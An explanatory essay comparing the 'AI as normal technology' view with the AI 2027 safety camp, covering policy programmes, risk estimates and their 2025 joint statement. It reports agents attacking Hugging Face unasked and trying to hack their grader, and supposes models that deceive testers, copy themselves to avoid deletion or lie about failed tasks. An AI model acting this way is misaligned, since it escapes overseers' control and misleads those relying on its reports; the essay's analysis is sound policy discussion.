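# What the "AI as normal technology" skeptics recommend, and how far AI safety advocates agree

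## Who the skeptics and the safety advocates are

"AI as normal technology" is a view of artificial intelligence that two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set out in April 2025. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the internet, that will transform the economy over decades and remain a tool people can control. A competing view holds that AI systems will soon surpass people at nearly everything and may escape human control. Safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want policy to start from that risk. Capability skeptics doubt that AI will soon gain the powers the catastrophe scenarios assume, though many expect it to matter greatly.

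The two camps have debated each other for years, but they recommend a surprising number of the same measures. In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement.

### The normal technology thesis

Narayanan teaches computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate at the center when they wrote the essay and had earlier worked on AI at Facebook, according to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, criticized products that claim to predict people's behavior but mostly fail to, but a reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend new work, found it "surprisingly bullish" about the generative models behind chatbots. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor plan to publish a book-length version in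 2027.

Their argument starts from the gap between what a technology can do in the laboratory and its effect on the world. They describe four stages between the two. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the social process through which adoption spreads, and it can require new habits, reorganized firms and different laws. Narayanan gives an example of this sequence in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide talk with the same title as the essay. Language models came first, then code editors with a model built in, and then individuals used those editors to make simple apps for themselves.

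Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little at first. The productivity benefits took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central generating station to show up in the statistics, because owners had to redesign whole plants around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. AlphaZero, an AI program that plays games, reached superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they have to practice on real roads, where errors can kill people, and the process has taken over two decades.

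"AI as Normal Technology" cites a sepsis prediction tool built by the medical records company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the physician already suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this keep adoption slow where mistakes could do serious harm, and that they should.

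Much of the disagreement over speed is about whether to measure AI's availability or its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are better as illustrations of the distinction than as measures of present use.

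Oddly, news about AI's abilities barely counts for or against the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow impact even if capabilities advance quickly, so when OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5 made some readers more sympathetic to their view, they told those readers they had misunderstood it. They added that a breakthrough the next day should not count against them either. This is consistent, but it leaves critics with less evidence to use against the thesis. The evidence that could count against it is mainly about how AI is used, especially fast adoption in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions about ability: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

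Narayanan and Kapoor do not use "normal" to mean minor or predictable. They point out that AI companions, and the delusions some users developed in long conversations with flattering chatbots, surprised most observers, while the expected wave of AI election manipulation failed to arrive. They reject the label "AI skeptics". By November 2026 they were announcing a research non-profit, STABL, with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They doubt, however, that capability turns into power over the world unless people and institutions let it.

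### Why they expect people to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. The fear is that more capable AI will gain more power, and that people will then lose control of it. Safety advocates tend to be pessimistic about keeping power from very capable systems, so they focus on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on limiting what the system can reach and do, and they regard alignment as one useful defense among many.

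Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate misalignment with a robot that is asked to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, it has followed the instruction literally but not as intended. They reply that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a consequential decision. The harder case is a system that behaves well under testing and badly once it has power. They call this kind of deception an important engineering problem and argue that better AI also improves the tools for detecting it.

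The reply would be weak if AI became superintelligent, meaning far more able than any human in science, strategy and everything else. The best chess programs already have such a lead in their one field, and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They argue that intelligence does not lie on a single scale, and that AI should be compared with people who are using AI themselves. They also argue that few real tasks resemble chess, where speed of calculation decides who wins.

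If they are right, controlling AI is a job for ordinary engineering and management. Auditors can examine a system before release, circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, and administrators can give it only the access its task requires. The authors predict that more and more human work will consist of this kind of supervision. They expect the market to enforce much of this control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and regulation to fill the gaps.

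"AI as Normal Technology" cites self-driving cars as evidence that the market rewards safety. Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is visible and easy to blame on someone. The essay also cites social media as a counterexample, where harms are hard to trace to a product and market forces arguably did not protect the public.

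*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, reduces their position to two claims: there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and people will choose to stay in the loop even when removing them would be quicker. The second claim looks shakier, since a firm or country that drops its human checks might outcompete those that keep them.

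### What the safety advocates fear

Two weeks before the essay, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, the best-known statement of the opposite view. It is a month-by-month scenario in which superhuman AI has a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The small group behind it includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher with a good record of technical predictions; Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; and Thomas Larsen, who did safety research before founding the Center for AI Policy. They treated 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were later. They fear that the race to build AI smarter than humans ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts it.

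Their scenario depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the simplest case, a model writes the code for training its successor, which then writes better code for training the next model. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the related notion of an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of crossing the threshold by 2028 at 60%, according to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026).

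The AI 2027 group sees recursive self-improvement as the center of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor gave it barely a paragraph, arguing that an AI cannot overcome external limits, such as regulation, drug trials or workers' habits, by redesigning itself. But in a footnote to their guide, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

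Arguments about when strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) will arrive need a definition of it. The 2025 joint statement defined it as AI that learns, adapts, acts alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. Superintelligence is well beyond that level. A firm could put a strong AGI in charge of its accounts one month and its sales team the next, and it would learn each job as well as the best human recruit.

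Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In an open letter, Bengio (2026) admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, until ChatGPT changed his mind. He now runs LawZero, a non-profit with CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments to build trustworthy AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He mainly fears that autonomous agents will escape human control while companies race to make them more powerful.

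Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. In 2023 the center organized a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He worries as much about malicious use, especially bioweapons, and rivalry between states as he does about AI that acts against its makers.

Dario Amodei, a former biologist, is the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of the day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists the risks of loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Safety advocates, like the skeptics, disagree among themselves. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026)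 thinks Amodei is too hopeful about what one country can achieve without an international agreement.

Open-weight models show how the camps differ. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, lets anyone download and run a copy. If the developer later discovers that the model gives good instructions for making a pathogen, it can close accounts on its own service but cannot recall the copies. Safety advocates see this as a reason to restrict such releases. Narayanan and Kapoor see wide availability as protection against a few companies or governments holding all the power.

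### What AI can do in December 2026

The technology has advanced a lot since the 2025 texts were written. AI models now work as agents that carry out long series of steps on a computer, alone or in large groups. Anthropic reported in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems. In November METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with code. Salvaggio is wary of that estimate because Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence, and was about to sell shares to the public.

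*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that forecasters have also changed their views. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software from late 2029 to mid 2028. But when Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents do open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where progress has been rapid, and tasks that call for judgment.

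In 2026, in a real example of misalignment, a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident fits poorly with the normal technology thesis, which locates risk in deployment, because agents being scored by a grader were evidently still in a developer's hands. It does fit the thesis in one respect, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

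Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, still called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote two months later that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Can people who disagree this deeply about the future of AI want the same laws, and for how long?

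## The 2025 essay's policy programme: resilience and "no regret" measures

In the last part of "AI as Normal Technology", their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss what governments should do while experts disagree. They do not expect the disagreement to end. They describe a well-established AI safety camp and an opposing camp that came together only in 2024, largely during the fight over a California AI safety bill. The camps hold different beliefs and also judge evidence differently, so new evidence may not reconcile them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want a way to choose policies without first knowing which camp is right.

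### Why they reject compromise

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise, the usual political response to two opposing camps, is unlikely to work for AI, because defending against the dangers one camp fears can worsen the dangers the other fears.

A law requiring a license to train very powerful models would help if superintelligence is possible and hard to control, because a government can monitor five licensed companies more easily than five hundred. If AI is normal technology, the law would mostly protect those five companies from competition. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people using AI for their own ends, in terrorism, cyberwarfare or, most commonly, business practices that deepen inequality, and they think concentrated power makes all of this worse. Open-weight models involve the opposite trade-off, because they spread power but nobody can recall them. A halfway policy, such as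 licensing only some developers, could weaken competition and still leave dangerous models unmonitored.

Narayanan put the priority bluntly in his slides for the World Bank: "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence."

The AI 2027 group thinks this dilemma is overdrawn. Its reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, was written mainly by Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario. Alexander knows of almost no safety group that wants to ban open models and leave the big companies alone. He expects the companies to reach a dangerous level long before open models do, so he would regulate the companies first. He also argues that a treaty under which the United States and China both slowed down would reduce the risks of both misalignment and concentrated power, because it would restrain the most powerful developers. This is a fair answer on open models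 but less convincing on concentration, since a government needs considerable power over AI to enforce such a treaty.

Both sides accept that some measures avoid the dilemma. For example, a law requiring AI companies to disclose how they test their systems would give the public useful information whether the danger is a biased hiring tool or a model that deceives its developers. Companies may object, but that dispute is between industry and outsiders and has little to do with superintelligence.

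### The case against risk probabilities

Another way to decide is to quantify the danger. If a disaster would kill 1,000 people and has a 10% chance of happening, a planner can count it as 100 deaths and compare that with the cost of preventing it. Economists call this maximizing expected utility, and safety advocates often reason this way about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify the 10%. They made the full argument in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but no such records exist for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these comparisons are little help in predicting whether people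 will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid large enough to end civilization, although no one has observed such an impact. They have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them work out how much rarer the large ones are. There is no comparable theory for estimating the risk from AI, because the unknowns are about technical progress and government.

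That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers too close to zero to see on a chart of the results.

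Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't use track records to decide whose forecasts of very rare disasters to trust, because a good record on elections is almost no evidence of whether someone exaggerates such risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first reports it accurately, but the second never gives a number below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

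They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They concede that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but they set those reasons aside because the people using the estimates are calling for restrictions and so bear the burden of proof.

One reader of the newsletter asked whether the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is also a forecast about an event without precedent, and they gave no more data for it than their opponents give for theirs. The objection seems right. Their argument undermines confident estimates of existential risk, but it does not show that leaving AI unrestricted is safer.

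### Setting aside "speculative" risks

The 2025 essay adds a distinction between kinds of uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and research could show whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in this class, along with the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war over the next decade is different, because whether it happens depends on events that have not happened yet.

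Alexander reads this as advice to give such risks low priority, though he admits the essay never says so outright. He doubts the line exists. Forecasters on the site Metaculus disagree about nuclear war too. A quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. No one has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust either, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat that erosion as a serious concern.

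His second objection is that people who dismiss a risk as speculative can end up acting as if they knew it was zero. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extended the growth curve and expected a pandemic. The other noted that very bad outcomes are rare and that the forecast depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as well abroad as in China. The second school was wrong, even though it was using a rule that usually works.

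Alexander has the stronger argument about categories. The future of AI depends on what companies, governments and criminals decide to do, which makes it look more like the nuclear case than the asteroid. But Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument doesn't depend on the category. They can still ask for stronger grounds before a government forbids something than before it pays for research, and they base their alternative on this difference.

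### Two tests for a policy

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes two tests for policy in place of probabilities. The first, value pluralism, is that policymakers should prefer measures that people with very different values can accept, and avoid restrictions on freedom that people can reasonably reject. The second, robustness, is that a measure should still help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumption turns out to be false.

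Suppose a government refuses a start-up a license because its model might be a step toward superintelligence. The founder thinks superintelligence is a confused idea, but loses the business because other people believe in it. If the government instead spends money on defenses against cyberattacks, the founder may object to the taxes but can keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor say many scholars opposed the California bill for this kind of reason. They thought the state had exceeded its authority, because only people who already shared the bill's premises found the state's justification persuasive.

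In 2026 they applied the idea to emergency powers. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted much of their economic argument but thought AI's dangers called for extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, lists three signs of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on expected harms that have not yet been seen, it burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger the justification it needs. They do not rule such measures out, and they regard American export controls on AI chips as modest.

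The tests' weakness is that they work best when society can survive its first mistake. If a government waits for evidence that a faulty hiring program has caused harm, it can still ban the program and compensate the victims. But safety advocates fear a disaster that leaves no one able to learn from it.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main recommendation from *Resilience* (2017), in which the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens of Arizona State University describe four ways to govern a technology whose dangers are uncertain.

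Risk analysis means estimating a danger in advance and reducing it to an acceptable level. It suits a new industrial chemical, which a laboratory can test on cells and animals. But where data are missing, it depends on assumptions, and estimates of the danger of dioxins from the same experiments have differed 1,600-fold.

Precaution means holding back a technology until its makers show that it is safe. Marchant and Stevens would apply this to experiments that make the H5N1 flu virus more contagious, because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. The drawback is that delay can also harm people by depriving them of any benefits the technology would have brought.

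Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. It suits self-driving car crashes, where the victims need compensation and the manufacturer needs a reason to improve. It fails if nobody can prove what caused an injury or if the company has gone bankrupt, and it came far too late for the workers who died from asbestos.

Resilience means preparing a system to cope with harm. An electricity company cannot prevent storms, but it can build a grid so that fewer homes lose power and crews can restore it sooner. Some tools are physical, such as stockpiles, backup systems and "kill switches" that turn off a machine. Others are legal, such as laws that expire unless legislators renew them, so that outdated rules don't remain in force through neglect.

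Marchant and Stevens use AI as their example of a technology suited to resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They think the first two approaches fit AI badly because its risks are so hard to identify before people use it. They consider liability better but limited, since causes are often unclear and the threat of lawsuits could discourage useful products. Narayanan and Kapoor also broaden the definition of resilience to include making a shock less likely to cause harm, as well as limiting the harm that does occur.

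For instance, thieves might steal the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen. The theft is a shock, but nobody has been hurt yet. To make the pathogen, the thieves still need materials, equipment and practical skill. If companies that make synthetic DNA check their orders and laboratories track dangerous materials, the plan may fail at this stage. The same checks could also stop a terrorist who had learned the method from a textbook.

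The 2017 article supports this choice less than it first appears to. Marchant and Stevens say the case for precaution is much stronger when a danger is serious and irreversible. They preferred resilience for AI because they judged the threat from superintelligence to be "diffuse and distant", which safety advocates now dispute. One of their tools for AI, a kill switch, is also of little use against a system that can stop people from pressing it. And they recommend combining all four approaches, with less precaution where resilience is strong. A safety advocate could accept their whole scheme and still want precaution for the most powerful models.

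### The four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures for AI into four groups:

- Measures that strengthen society in general by protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
- Measures that build the capacity to respond: more research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, public understanding of AI, and more trust within the AI community.
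- Measures against particular dangers that help whatever AI becomes: early warning systems, defenses against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and requirements to report harmful incidents.
- Measures that help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control: more competition, including open model releases; wide access to AI for defense; and "polycentricity", which means having several regulators, ideally competing with one another, instead of one in charge of everything.

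"AI as Normal Technology" calls the first three groups "no regret" policies, and whistleblower protection shows why. Suppose an engineer learns that her company has hidden the results of a failed safety test. Letting her speak without losing her job would benefit patients if the test was about bad medical advice, and might benefit everyone if it was about a model that copied itself to another computer to avoid deletion. Legislators can pass the law without deciding which case is more likely.

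Open releases, by contrast, help in a normal world by letting more researchers study a model, more companies compete and more defenders use it, but in a world with dangerous superintelligence they could put something uncontrollable on thousands of computers at once. Having several regulators poses a milder version of this problem, since a developer stopped by one might find another more willing. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth group "cautiously" for now, while getting better at changing course.

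The boundary between the groups is not always clear. *AI as Normal Technology* counts incentives for defenders to adopt AI as no regret, but puts wide access to AI for defense in the fourth group. Alexander points out that defensive AI protects nobody if the defender's system is misaligned too. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, China and the United States rely on AI systems to guard against each other, and the two systems make a deal. Someone who takes that possibility seriously could regret having used AI to defend the power grid.

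Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help useful AI spread, which safety advocates discuss much less. They do not think the benefits will arrive automatically. They cite a 2000 US law that helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures valid, and the 2016 rules that gave drone operators clear requirements. For AI, they suggest worker training, open government data, a more reliable electricity grid, and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They warn governments against rushing their own use of AI, as New York City did with a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

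### A worked example

A small calculation shows why people with opposite expectations can support the same measure. Suppose the future is either a normal world or one in which superintelligence arrives and is hard to control, and let p be the probability of the second. The payoffs below are invented and come from neither camp.

| Measure | Normal world | Superintelligence world | Better than doing nothing when |
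|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | +2 | +2 | p has any value |
| Open release | +3 | −10 | p is below 3/13 (about 23%) |
| Licensing | −4 | +8 | p is above 1/3 (about 33%) |

The expected value of open release is 3 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, or 3 − 13p, which is positive only if p is below 3/13. The expected value of licensing is −4 × (1 − p) + 8 × p, or −4 + 12p, which is positive only if p is above 1/3. Transparency has an expected value of 2 whatever p is, so it is the only one of the three with a positive expected value when p is between 3/13 and 1/3.

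Suppose a skeptic puts p at 5% and a safety advocate puts it at 60%. The skeptic values open release at 2.35 and licensing at −3.4, while the advocate values them at −4.8 and 3.2. Each wants to block what the other wants most, but both will vote for transparency, and they can do so without discussing p. This is roughly the kind of agreement Narayanan and Kapoor hope for.

But neither the skeptic nor the advocate ranks transparency first. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill this year, the skeptic would prefer one that promotes open models, and the advocate would prefer one that creates a license. Transparency ranks first only for people who put p between 1/13 and 1/2. So even when a measure is worth passing at every value of p, its priority can still depend on p.

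The choice between measures within the no-regret groups also depends on p. Suppose a government can fund only one of two measures: support for local newspapers, worth +3 in a normal world and nothing in the other, or research on detecting deceptive AI, worth +1 and +6. It would regret neither, but the newspapers are the better buy if p is below 1/4 and the research is if p is above it. Narayanan and Kapoor can decide which measures are acceptable without considering p, but a finance minister has to consider it when choosing which to fund.

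The 2025 essay argues that AI safety research concentrates too much on harmful capabilities. As a compromise, it proposes more funding for questions such as how criminals actually use AI. Alexander replies that papers on bias, fairness and similar concerns already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the major AI conferences. He sees the supposed compromise as more money for the side that already has most of it.

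In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a similar program but start from the opposite premise, that there is a real possibility AI will transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and within ten years. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while hiring experts, gathering information and preparing the legal powers they may need. They think the stakes justify almost unlimited spending, even on measures with a 95% chance of being useless. Narayanan and Kapoor could support many of the same measures, but they could not justify the budget this way, because the argument multiplies a guessed probability by an enormous benefit.

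The example also doesn't account for some choices being harder to reverse than others. A legislature can repeal a licensing requirement, although Winter and Bullock warn that regulations tend to outlast their usefulness. Releasing an open model is harder to reverse, because nobody can withdraw it once people have copied it. The word "cautiously" therefore fits the fourth group poorly, since a government may learn only after the release that it should change course.

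Open release fails the essay's own robustness test. One possible reply is that developers are free to publish their work unless the state has good reason to stop them, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a serious argument against banning open models, but a weaker one for promoting them.

The two camps also disagree about the payoffs, not only about p. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that limiting AI to a few developers would, with few exceptions, make catastrophe more likely in the long run. If they are right, the +8 for licensing should be negative, and no value of p would justify licensing.

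### Why governments neglect the easy measures

Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute that the United States has done little to adopt these measures, even though they are supposed to be widely acceptable. They write that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing or safe harbors, which are promises not to sue or ban researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

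They argue that resilience is harder to enact than restrictions on AI companies because it depends on so many people. To protect hospitals, schools and power grids from AI-assisted attacks, Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local administrators have to fix their own systems. Any of them can delay or refuse. A president, by contrast, can restrict a handful of AI companies with an order. Many people also find it satisfying that a restriction puts the cost on the companies that created the risk.

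This candid admission weakens their case somewhat, because a program made up of many ordinary tasks is a poor fit for a government that does such tasks badly. They reply that neglecting resilience now will leave politicians with only the harsher measures later.

### Whether control is enough, and whether to wait

The policy programme depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people can control advanced AI without fully solving alignment. If they are wrong, audits and limits on access may only delay a loss of control, and someone would have to make the systems trustworthy in the meantime.

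The AI Futures Project disagrees. Alexander accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, and in the group's own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But he doubts that control will work for long against AI that is much more capable than humans. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides the enemies of computer security into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will stop everyone except Mossad, which nothing will stop. Spy agencies therefore check whether their own employees are working for the enemy, as well as protecting their computers. Alexander thinks AI developers need to do the equivalent by aligning their systems.

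Narayanan and Kapoor maintained their position in their later guide, writing that control without alignment does not even seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents makes this sound too confident, because OpenAI failed to contain those agents even though they were far from superintelligent.

The other disagreement is about how far ahead to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for whatever follows the normal period. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Alexander could not get them to name a date, so he guesses from the comparison that they mean 50 to 100 years from now. He says it would be wrong to wait even if the delay is that long. As examples of problems left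 to later generations, he cites doctors who overprescribed antibiotics for decades, which led to bacteria that almost no drug can kill, and cities that built too few houses, where most people now cannot afford a home.

His examples support preparation only where people know what to prepare. Doctors could have prescribed fewer antibiotics, but nobody in 1780 could have written a useful safety code for electrical wiring. Winter and Bullock offer a more practical reason to start early. A government needs years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure ways to test AI systems, so it will probably be too late if it waits until the danger is obvious. This is true whether the danger is five or fifty years away, and the government can start without knowing in detail what the danger will be.

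Despite these objections, Alexander describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents." He lists transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation among the policies they share. He disagrees with them about how to trade one risk against another. He thinks they would usually give less weight to extinction, while he wants governments to allow for the possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

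Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer him point by point because they thought the two sides would only talk past each other. But their guide corrected an omission in the essay, which had presented resilience mainly as a defense against catastrophe. They now said it was also important for diffuse harms, which build up across many people without any single disaster. The delusions that some chatbot users developed are an example. Hospitals can rehearse for a cyberattack, but no one had prepared for these delusions, and the first sign of them might have been a few psychiatrists comparing cases. A society can respond to such harms only if someone is looking for them and institutions can act on the findings.

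Narayanan and Kapoor added that common ground on policy mattered more to them than agreement in beliefs. They wrote that even the relatively easy measures would be a huge challenge in practice, and that if those failed, there was little hope for the radical ones. By then they were already working on a joint statement with the AI 2027 group.

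## The joint statement of November 2025

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk on November 12, 2025, sets out what the two camps share in eleven points, five of them forecasts and six about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 group. The sixth author, Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, brought the others together and wrote the first draft.

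The six authors kept their opposing views of the long run and asked what both sides expected in the next few years and what both wanted done. They did not look for a middle ground between the two views. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had devoted part of their guide to why one is hard to find.

### A workshop that looked for disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended, along with people from frontier developers, government and universities. They looked for a strongly held disagreement about the near term and were surprised not to find one. Carlini then drafted the statement from conversations at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve, and elsewhere.

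The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why they failed. It describes several ways the automation of AI research could go. In one, AI takes over a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and a 20% boost eventually becomes a thousandfold one. In another, the same process yields too little to sustain itself and levels off. In a third, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

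The fourth model applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI does a share p of the work k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k). If AI does 80% of a company's research 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Even infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 5, because people would still do the remaining fifth at their old pace. A hundredfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 99% of the work.

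While AI does only a little of the research, all four models predict roughly the same modest gains. Two people can therefore agree about the next few years even if one expects an explosion later and the other a plateau, but those years may not show who is right. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away evidence against it. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a skeptic sees limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software tools. When AI takes over more research tasks, the person expecting fast progress sees the start of an acceleration, while the skeptic thinks AI has taken the easy tasks first.

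### The shared forecasts

The six authors picture strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", faster and cheaper than real ones. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. People whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. AI research will speed up, though not dramatically, and AI will mostly serve as a tool that cannot work alone for long periods.

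They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the decade. A bookkeeper who loses work to software can retrain as an auditor, but strong AGI would learn auditing at least as well and probably sooner.

Each side added a reservation. The AI 2027 team thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it spends a long time matching top people in most jobs but not all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scaling up language models in a laboratory can produce strong AGI. They think it would need long practice in the real world, which would limit the pace. But they accept that if someone does develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is a clearer test of their thesis than a new model release, which they refuse to count as evidence for or against it.

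In the third forecast, both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would outscore the best people on every capability benchmark, or standard test, in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor attach little importance to this, because a system that fixes isolated software bugs better than any person may still be unable to do a software engineer's job. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 team accepts that scores overstate usefulness, but thinks they do so by a smaller margin. It treats some research engineering benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

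The authors also expected AI to keep failing at simple things. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book a flight to London instead, whereas an AI agent might get lost on the site, fail to book anything and then lie about it. The AI 2027 authors thought developers would probably fix such flaws within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

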